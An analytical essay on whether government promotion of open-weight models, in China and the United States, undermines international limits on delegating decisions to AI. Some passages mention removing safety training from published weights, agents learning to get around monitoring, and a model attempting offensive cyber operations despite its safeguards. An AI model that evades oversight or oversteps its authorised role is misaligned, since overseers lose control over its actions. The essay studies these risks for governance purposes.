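# Government support for open-weight AI and the prospects for international limits on delegation to AI

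## Limits on delegation and what published weights change

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, alter them and run the model. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, so users send requests to the developer's service or to a cloud company licensed to host the model.

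Governments more often say "open source", which today usually includes open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that the phrase overstates what developers share, because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. For questions of control, though, the missing parts matter less than the weights, which are enough to run a model and to retrain it for another purpose.

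Published weights let a country or a company keep its data at home, adapt a model to a neglected language, audit it independently and rely less on a few foreign suppliers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts these as real benefits, though it argues against publishing the most capable models. Unlike users of any hosted service, a government that holds the weights can also run a model inside a classified network cut off from the internet, with no supplier relationship and no usage policy to negotiate. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this point about gpt-oss.

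The same independence also complicates efforts to agree internationally that AI may not make certain decisions, or may make them only under set conditions, because no supplier is monitoring how these users run the model.

### Delegation and limits on it

Delegation to AI means handing decisions or tasks to a system that acts without a person deciding each step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that authority, responsibility and accountability move with the task. It describes a range from simple outsourcing to fully autonomous agents that can pursue sub-goals without explicit permission. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can independently take actions toward complex goals with limited human oversight.

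How much someone has delegated to an AI system depends on what the system may do with its output. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, which controls which traffic enters a network. A system that recommends a change to the firewall needs much less authority than one that makes the change, though both could use the same model.

A limit on delegation is a rule that keeps some decisions with people or sets conditions on AI taking them. A law might require human sign-off, so that no bank refuses a loan until a named employee has approved the refusal. It might cap an agent's autonomy, for example by letting it spend a fixed sum or work a fixed number of hours before a person has to review what it has done. Or it might ban AI from one domain outright, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. An inspector would have to look for different things in each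 case. Sign-off leaves a record of every decision, while checking a cap requires some measurement of the running system. To verify a ban, the inspector has to establish that something is absent, which is harder, although the search is at least narrower if the ban covers only a few guarded sites.

### Why anyone wants such limits

People propose limits on delegation for many reasons, including accountability and fairness to the people affected. The reason that most clearly calls for an international agreement comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system ever rebelling. All three serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human workers, officials and taxpayers.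 Replacing those people with AI weakens both kinds of influence. In one of the paper's examples, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

No single actor has to want this outcome. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does faster and more cheaply falls behind firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Each may delegate more than it would like to in order to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest possible remedies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and less autonomy for AI in particular domains, and they say that success would depend on international coordination. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks that stopping people from using a better tool would take far more coordination and far more intrusive rules than stopping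 its development.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the assumption, which it finds in several versions of the scenario, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. The criticism is fair, since a society that is losing control might also stop funding or tolerating AI. But people who doubt the scenario's outcome can still want a person to decide on loans or missiles, and open models pose the same difficulty for that more modest goal.

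### What publication does to each control point

A rule on AI could apply at any of five points: the developer, the publication of the model, the hosting service, the chips, or the organisation that uses the model.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. The only remaining protections are whatever safeguards the developer trained into the weights and the licence, and neither is very reliable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of training examples can undo a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues recall the allegation that Meta's models had served Chinese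 military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited it.

A more durable defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns, for instance, how to enhance a pathogen. Filtering does not help limit delegation, because a model that can advise a loan officer already has the knowledge to decide the application itself. In practice developers leave the boundary between advising and deciding to the user. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, warns that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" (Kimi 2026) and advises users who want firm boundaries to write them into the model's standing instructions, which those users can also delete.

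A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards, so publication works as a control point only once. Conditions can be set before release. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last, according to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for the company. After publication, copies multiply. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of variants on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard. The site can take a variant down, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

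Publishing a model's weights makes hosting by a company optional. Any cloud company may offer the model to customers, and a state can regulate the companies on its territory. China, for example, has detailed rules for generative AI services hosted in the country. But users may also self-host, which means running the model on hardware they own or rent. A company that rents out hardware knows the customer's name and how many chips the customer is paying for, but usually not what the model is deciding. If the user owns the hardware, no rental company has even that information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping out of control, describes a fully local agent as having no billing relationship, no standard layer of governance and no third party able to see what it does.

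Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the chips to run it, and how much that constrains a user depends on the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and AMD (2026) measured its weights at about 1.56 terabytes. AMD ran the model on one server with eight of its top accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI) but made no claims about speed. The guide to *Kimi K3* from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, likewise gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum, and several machines for production traffic. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 and has never confirmed list prices, but a single unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the price of a rack at $6 million to $6.5 million. At that rate, eight chips would come to around $700,000. A mid-sized company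 could therefore get the largest published model to answer questions, but running it at full capacity for many users takes millions of dollars of equipment.

Small models, however, can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. The smallest of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models need about one to three gigabytes of memory in compressed form, and the 12-billion-parameter version needs 6.7, by Google's figures. These models are weaker than larger ones, but Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) advertises multi-step planning and autonomous action on the device. Export controls and chip registries will not detect someone delegating decisions to a model on a laptop.

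Even for the large models, tracking chips is an imprecise way to limit delegation, because a chip count shows how much computing an organisation can do but not whether a person approved the result. More ambitious schemes would build controls into the hardware, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) collects the political objections to them. A remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries, and the hardware that enforces a safety rule could also be used to restrict civil liberties or entrench an authoritarian government.

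A state can still regulate the organisation using the model. Publishing the weights does not change a bank's licence, a hospital's duty of care or an army's chain of command, and a state can punish any of them for delegating a forbidden decision, whichever model they used, but finding out that they did so is difficult. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) holds that regulators must be able to supervise how firms use AI, and takes monitoring by the firm, or directly by the regulator, to be the obvious method. It also cautions that training may teach agents to get around monitoring that stands between them and their goal. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act, drafted before agents were in wide use, divides up monitoring and enforcement in ways that can suit agents badly. Both problems arise with closed models too, but once a model's weights are published,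 the organisation using it is, for many purposes, the only place where regulators can look for forbidden delegation.

### An example: a person must approve every loan refusal

Suppose a country requires a bank employee to approve each loan refusal, and a bank uses an AI model to assess applications. An inspector wants to know whether employees really approve the refusals or the model issues them by itself. What the inspector can find out depends partly on where the model runs.

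| What the inspector wants | Hosted closed model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The file on each refusal, with the approving employee's name and the time | The bank has it | The bank has it |
| An outside record of when and how often the bank used the model | The provider may have it, if it keeps logs and the law can compel it to share them | Nobody has it; a cloud landlord can confirm only that the bank rented chips |
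| The exact model that assessed a past application | The provider may have changed or withdrawn it since | The bank can keep it, and the inspector can run it again |
| Alterations to the model | The provider knows of those it allows | Only the bank knows, unless the inspector examines its copy |
| Whether the employee gave the case any thought | Neither company's records settle this | The bank's records do not settle this |

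When a bank hosts its own model, the main loss to the inspector is the provider's separate record of use. If the bank reports that its model assessed 500 applications in a week but the provider billed it for 5,000, the inspector can ask about the difference. A bank that self-hosts keeps the only records and can edit them.

This is a loss of corroboration, but it is easy to overstate. The provider of a hosted model saw the requests and answers but not the approvals, because the bank acted on the answers in its own systems. If the provider is in another country, the inspector may not get its logs at all.

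Self-hosting even has an advantage for the inspector. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that open weights let the adopter control when its version changes, but also make it responsible for maintenance. A bank that keeps the version it used in March can hand it over in November, and the inspector can rerun the March applications through it. If the bank hasn't altered the model, the inspector can also compare its files with the public ones. These checks fail if the bank lies about which model it ran, but lying also creates evidence that an employee could leak.

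Some of the best evidence concerns staffing and caseloads rather than the model. If the bank refuses 2,000 applicants a day and employs three people to approve refusals, each for eight hours, they have about 43 seconds per case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without real scrutiny gives little protection. An inspector can count staff and refusals whether the model runs in a data centre abroad or in the bank's own building.

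The rule can also fail in a subtler way, regardless of how the model is hosted. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off on decisions. For example, a loan officer who sees a risk score, a summary and a highlighted "refuse" button keeps formal authority, but the system may hold real authority.

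The bank is also an easy case, because the state already inspects its files and can revoke its licence. An unlicensed lender with a laptop has no licence to lose and no regular inspections, so a provider able to cut off service would have been much more useful there.

### The argument that open models and limits on delegation conflict

Put as strongly as it reasonably can be, the case against combining the two runs like this:

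1. Some decisions ought to stay with people, and competition will push firms and states to hand them to AI anyway.
2. A limit that binds only one country puts that country at a disadvantage. Limits on delegation therefore have to be international, and each state party (a state that has formally bound itself to the agreement) has to be able to enforce them and to satisfy the others that it does.
3. Enforcement depends on developers and hosting services, because only they can watch and stop an AI system independently of the person using it.
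4. Published weights take developers and hosting services out of the picture, for users in every country, and no later decision can put them back.
5. Governments whose consent any agreement would need promote published weights, for reasons they will not give up.
6. So those governments cannot accept international limits on delegation, or cannot keep the ones they accept.

Premise 3 looks the weakest. The bank's inspector did not need the provider for most purposes, and would not have needed it at all if the staffing figures had been bad enough. Premise 4 needs a qualification, because few users can run the largest models without hardware from a cloud company, which a state could regulate. Premise 5 can be checked against each country's record.

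One could also object that publication does not make the danger worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their framework because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release exacerbates them relative to closed release. A developer of open-weight models co-wrote that judgment, which is a reason for some caution. Even if the judgment is right, open release might still remove a means of enforcing a rule against the danger. Tse and colleagues grant that developers lose sight of how people use their models, and they name distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control.

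The conclusion also runs together three ways in which a state's support for open models might undercut a limit on delegation.

Published weights might make a limit on delegation unenforceable within a state that signs it. The state's citizens and firms could run the models on their own hardware, and its inspectors could not tell who was complying. This is a modest problem if the rule applies to banks, but a severe one if it applies to private individuals running agents on their own machines.

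Or publishing weights might make the limit unenforceable abroad. A state may supervise its own firms well, but it cannot recall the models it has encouraged them to publish, even when those models run in countries that never signed or that signed and do not inspect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern because the risks spread across borders irreversibly once the weights are released. A state that publishes nothing still has to deal with everyone else's models on its own territory, so its abstention achieves little unless the other publishers abstain as well.

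Finally, a state might be able to enforce the limit but hesitate because doing so would hinder its own aims. A government that wants its companies' models used around the world will be reluctant to order those companies to withhold weights, or to attach conditions that send foreign users to a competitor. Its reluctance will depend on the rule. Requiring banks to keep a person in charge of refusals would barely affect an open-model strategy. Requiring developers to publish only models with a built-in human approval step would hinder that strategy considerably and achieve little, since anyone who downloaded the model could remove the step.

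## China's support for open models

The fifth premise of that argument was that governments promote published weights for reasons they will not give up. China is the natural first test because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Its leaders have praised "open source" in AI policy since 2017 while insisting that AI stay controllable. How committed they are to open models depends on what they gain from them and how much of the openness was their decision.

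### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

"Open-Source and Open" is the last of four basic principles in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Under that principle, the State Council called on universities, companies and research institutes to share their work, on military and civilian researchers to exchange results, and on China to take part in AI research abroad.

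The drafters used the phrase to mean sharing software and technical advances across the economy. They were not thinking of language models, since, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the Google paper behind today's models had only just come out. Officials have since stretched the phrase to cover published weights. The concern with control dates from the same plan, in which the State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and asked for research both on machines that make decisions autonomously and on systems that keep a human in the loop.

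Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten them when they feel strong. From 2020, regulators fined and investigated the big internet companies and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then made it obvious that China had fallen behind, just as its economy was slowing badly. When the internet regulator proposed in April 2023 that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, scholars and companies objected, and the final rules that July were milder.

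DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and it put Chinese developers at or near the global frontier. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. A month earlier, the company had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

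In a repeat of the earlier cycle, newly confident leaders would now have tightened control, but they did so only in part. Singer and Sheehan think this was because confidence and economic growth had diverged for the first time since 2017. AI companies looked strong while the wider economy was weak, and a weak economy had always been the argument for leaving companies alone.

### What the state did and what companies chose

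The government can take little direct credit for R1. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and, as far as Meinhardt and colleagues can tell, had "limited — if any — direct state support". Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention. The state's earlier, more general contribution was to train large numbers of engineers, pay for public research and support computing infrastructure. Some local governments now specifically fund projects that work with open-source communities, and Z.AI has state investors.

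After DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese state eagerly adopted the company's models and began to guard the company more closely. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had reportedly built versions of the models into their systems. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials in Zhejiang were screening DeepSeek's would-be investors and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees had handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Restricting employees' travel while letting anyone download the model makes sense if officials think the know-how for building the next model is worth more than the weights of the last one.

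The companies had their own reasons to publish weights. One of the most practical was that American export controls have made advanced chips hard to get in China. A developer that runs its model only on its own machines needs chips to serve users as well as to train its next model. Once the weights are public, users and other cloud companies can supply the hardware to run the model. Webster adds that other start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how much an open release could help them attract investors and talent.

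Chinese companies also have to overcome distrust abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, has said the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes him explaining that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning they will not send their data to a Chinese company's service. They may accept a model they can run themselves.

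Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, offers its Qwen models as the base layer of business software and hopes that people who start with a free model will end up renting its servers. DeepSeek and Z.AI have no cloud of their own and work with clients across other companies' infrastructure. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt whether anyone yet knows how lucrative these strategies will be.

Companies that publish their models for commercial reasons can stop if their interests change. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models before the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model in 2026. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, but asked for a share of the revenue that other companies earn by hosting them. Kendra Schaefer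 of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, expects rising training costs to make closed models increasingly attractive.

Cheung and Wang give the state a larger role. They call support for open weights a calculated strategy to make up for a shortage of computing power. Outside developers improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they hold. That could matter a good deal, since Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. These benefits are real, but most of the evidence that officials were counting on them dates from after R1, so the government more likely adopted open weights after seeing them succeed than planned that success. Either way, Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it at least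 tolerates each new release.

### The AI Plus opinions

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to the state-media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for better domestic chips and software, as well as new laws and risk monitoring. Four months later the State Council (2025) published its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus, which set out how ministries and provinces should spread AI through the economy up to 2035.

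Point 11 of the opinions, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers open source. The State Council wants to:

- support open-source AI communities and bring models, tools and datasets together in them;
- set up ways to evaluate and reward contributions, with universities encouraged to count them towards students' course credit and the recognition of academic staff;
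- help companies, universities and research institutes look for new ways of applying open-source work;
- build a community that is open to the world and develop "internationally influential" projects and tools.

A separate passage on global cooperation describes AI as an international public good and calls for open and accessible technology to help countries of the Global South. The State Council encourages openness in these passages, but it does not order any company to publish a model or promise that companies may always do so.

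The adoption targets are much more definite. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These figures cover devices and agents together, and the State Council counts connected cars, AI phones, smart home appliances and wearables among the devices. It doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of. If enough people bought AI phones, China could reach 90 percent with agents making hardly any decisions.

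Still, the State Council's opinions clearly favor delegating more work to AI. The Council wants agents in finance, law, transport and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It wants industrial systems that are better at perceiving, deciding and acting. In government offices, it wants AI to plan services proactively and handle paperwork from start to finish, and says this work should proceed in a safe, steady and orderly way. In public safety, it wants AI to improve "command and decision-making".

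The opinions don't reserve any decision for a person. Point 14, on security, deals with opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These measures are meant to make a system work properly, but a bank's model could be accurate, unbiased and closely monitored and still refuse loans without a person making the decision.

Open models are one way to reach the targets. Singer and Sheehan observe that it would make no economic sense for each province to train a frontier model, whereas a free one lets local governments build their own applications at a fraction of the cost. Officials also have career reasons to adopt AI. After the 2017 plan, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to buy AI to show that they were carrying out the leadership's priorities, and Singer and Sheehan saw the same rush after R1.

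This suggests that China would resist a limit on delegation because of its plans to automate, more than because of its support for open models. For example, a rule that a bank employee must approve each loan refusal would not affect point 11. It would hinder an official who has promised to automate lending by 2027, and that official would object just as much if every Chinese model were closed.

### Open models as a means of influence

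By late 2025 Chinese models had spread widely. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and that 63 percent of the new variants uploaded there that month were based on Chinese models. Over the year to August, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads on the site, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers.

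According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), China's open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. The state news agency gives no source or method. Meinhardt and colleagues chart cumulative Hugging Face downloads for four leading model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and none was much above 400 million as of October 2025. Xinhua's total may include other sites, image and speech models, nine more months of growth, and repeat downloads by machines that fetch the same files every time they restart. The figure is best read as a sign that the government is proud of how often these models are downloaded.

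It is not obvious how much China gains from downloads alone. The Chinese government cannot switch off a copy running on a server in Nairobi, and users can fairly easily remove the political censorship that Chinese developers train into their models. China's influence comes mostly from what people use along with the weights. Huawei, for instance, sells DeepSeek's models in South Africa as part of its cloud service, and a customer who takes the whole package depends on Huawei whether or not the model is open. Schaefer sees an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology more broadly, since there are few cheap American open models.

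Some Chinese scholars also hope that Chinese models will give China influence over rules. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who argues that countries adopting Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this using technology to carry rules. If he is right, China could spread a norm about human approval in the same way, provided it had one. But users can discard a norm that comes with a downloaded model as easily as the model's other safeguards, so China would have to spread it through procurement terms, training courses and technical standards.

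### Xi's speech of July 2026

On July 17, 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. The occasion was partly commercial, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before. Xi (2026) asked in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* how to ensure security "when algorithm is part of decision making", which is close to the question of delegation. He then offered four observations.

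In the first, on openness, he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, on risk, he said governments should have laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The third was about cultural diversity. In the last, on global governance, he asked for a framework based on consensus "at an early date". Near the end he returned to risk, saying that because AI was advancing at a staggering speed, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

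Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described Xi's speech as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, reads the line on open source as a restatement of China's existing position, nearly identical to a line in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. He had expected stronger language if the leadership were fully committed, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to other countries. He was also struck that Xi began his conclusion with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which he takes as a possible hint that the present policy could change too.

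China's language about control is also easy to misread. Sheehan traces "always under human control" to ethical norms written in 2021 by a committee advising the science ministry. "Controllable" is older and vaguer. In the 2010s it meant roughly that the state should control the technology its country relies on. In the early 2020s it came to cover the fear that people might lose control of AI, and officials now also use it for industrial machinery that malfunctions. China could have full control in the 2010s sense, by running Chinese models on Chinese chips, while its agencies left every routine decision to software.

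Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the reference to "loss of control" Xi's first known mention of such risks specific to AI. He had been growing warier for some time. In a speech to scientists on July 8, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats this as a step up from earlier warnings that things might go wrong. Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about a superintelligence with aims of its own. She sees signs of a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgment and power, in an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the conference speech.

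That idea is very close to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it is the best evidence here that a limit on delegation could find supporters in Beijing, but it comes from only one essay. Xi's sentence about human control does not by itself commit anyone to keeping a person involved in any particular decision, and the AI Plus targets were still in force when he said it.

The speech also marked the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed at the same conference a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with six regional groupings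 and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan thinks the training could prove very modest, and suspects that China's strained public finances will limit the rest.

WAICO's functions matter more for limits on delegation than its gifts do. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting an open-source ecosystem, according to RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states. WAICO would therefore be an unlikely place to negotiate restrictions on publishing weights. It could conceivably agree on how banks or ministries should record human approval, since that would be a technical standard. It is unclear whether such a standard would spread. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies have not been especially successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced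 by WAICO.

### What might lead Beijing to stop the releases

Webster argues that the speech settled nothing. He reads Xi's first two observations together, as a new version of an old party doctrine that development and security depend on each other. Chinese leaders know that the two can conflict and insist on having both. In his view, they have embraced open models but give equal weight to control, and they have not yet decided how to balance the two. His reading fits the record since 2017 better than a simple commitment to openness does, and it makes it useful to ask what might lead them to favor control over openness.

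Webster thinks domestic politics is unlikely to be the trigger, although observers often guess that dissidents would use an uncensored model to get around state controls and organise a revolt. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and watch what users do, so the state could probably trace the attempt with or without AI. Developers also build some political discipline into the weights, services hosted in China face strict rules, and the best models need expensive hardware to run at full capacity. Discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the regime anyway.

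The hardware point is the weakest of these, because small models run on a laptop and keep improving. The point about platforms does not depend on it. Chinese dissidents have always found it harder to get leaflets to readers than to write them. Singer and Sheehan add that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a post on social media can reach millions.

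Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. Anthropic's Mythos model found long-standing flaws in widely used software, and the company at first let only trusted organisations use it. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that capable, criminals and hostile states could use it to attack Chinese systems. Webster imagines a disaster outside China that people trace to a Chinese model, and compares the likely recriminations with those over Covid.

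Even so, he would not expect officials to act as soon as a model reached a given score. China was already vulnerable to the most capable foreign intelligence services, which already have strong tools. A release makes a real difference only if some group has the skill, computing power and desire to attack China and lacks only a better model. So far officials have evidently judged the danger acceptable, although American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

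A demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen might also alarm the leadership, but the leadership could respond by making developers filter their training data or strengthen refusals, without banning open releases. Being behind the United States also gives China some time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI brings nasty surprises, the Americans will probably encounter them first. It is uncertain how much time China has. Webster gives the usual Silicon Valley estimate of about six months, while DeepSeek's founder has told investors that China's lack of computing power puts it two years behind. An American accident would help Chinese officials decide about the next model, but they could not take back models already published.

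Chinese lawyers have been working out how to restrict open models partially. At a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of ordinary open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would as a rule stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help users synthesise chemical or biological weapons. Cheung and Wang believe the government is moving towards such a tiered system. They cite a Reuters report from July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. No tiered system had become law when they wrote in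 August.

All these triggers and tiers concern what a model might help an attacker do or what a foreign rival might learn from it, not who makes the decisions in a bank or a town hall. A tiered system could keep China's most dangerous models off the internet and still leave the published ones fully able to run a loan office. Handing such work to AI would look like success under AI Plus, and it causes no single disaster that would make the leadership reconsider.

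## The 2025 US AI Action Plan and American open models

American officials twice considered restricting the publication of model weights before the White House began promoting open weights in July 2025. Both times they left developers free to publish but described the decision as provisional.

### The NTIA report and the Diffusion rule

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study published model weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported in July 2024 on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could also serve military or criminal ends. It concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of their weights "at this time". The AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open models, quoted that passage with approval.

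NTIA wanted officials to watch for specific risks and be ready to respond quickly. For evidence, it suggested data from developers and independent auditors, safety test results, and indicators of how models affect the economy and society. These indicators could in principle include how many decisions organisations hand to AI.

Part of the case for restraint was geopolitical. NTIA reasoned in the report's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter that a national AI industry takes data centres, training programmes and years of work, so a country that can download a good American model may not make its own. Widespread use of American models would then help the United States set international norms. Access to these models might also lead developing countries to reduce or avoid their use of models from "countries of concern", such as China.

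NTIA also took the risks of publishing model weights seriously. A hostile army could run an American model on its own machines without the developer knowing, perhaps to recognize targets or coordinate drone swarms. Publication could also undercut the export controls on chips, because a rival could download a trained model instead of using its own computing power to train one. Leading Chinese labs had already borrowed the architecture and training methods of Meta's Llama 2 to build models about as good. NTIA did not know how much this added to what China could do with its own models.

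These drawbacks depended on an American lead. In 2024, according to NTIA, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so an American release often gave rivals something they lacked. That was much less true after R1. Withholding American weights now denies China less, and the foreign users NTIA hoped to win can choose good Chinese models instead.

The other decision came in the Biden administration's last week, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. Most of the rule rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations,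 with exceptions for close allies.

BIS exempted published weights altogether, writing that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that there was also a legal reason, since American export regulations do not cover technology that has already been published.

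The exemption also covered closed models trained with less compute than the largest open model, because BIS saw little reason for anyone to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt, and each larger open release would have raised that threshold.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The rescission removed the control on closed weights but changed nothing directly for open models. *Sovereign by necessity?*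 (2026) points out that the underlying legal authority survived, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's closed models.

### The plan's section on open models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. According to CSET, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (the president's AI adviser) and Marco Rubio (the secretary of state) wrote the plan. Its section on open models has two paragraphs of argument and five recommended actions. AGORA's database of AI policy documents reproduces the section in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

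The plan cites the usual benefits of open models for start-ups, businesses and government offices, and adds that academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reviewed the text line by line in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* and found this part sensible. He added that most start-ups adapting open models used Alibaba's Qwen, while larger companies hesitated to adopt Chinese models.

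The White House wants the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". It argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research.

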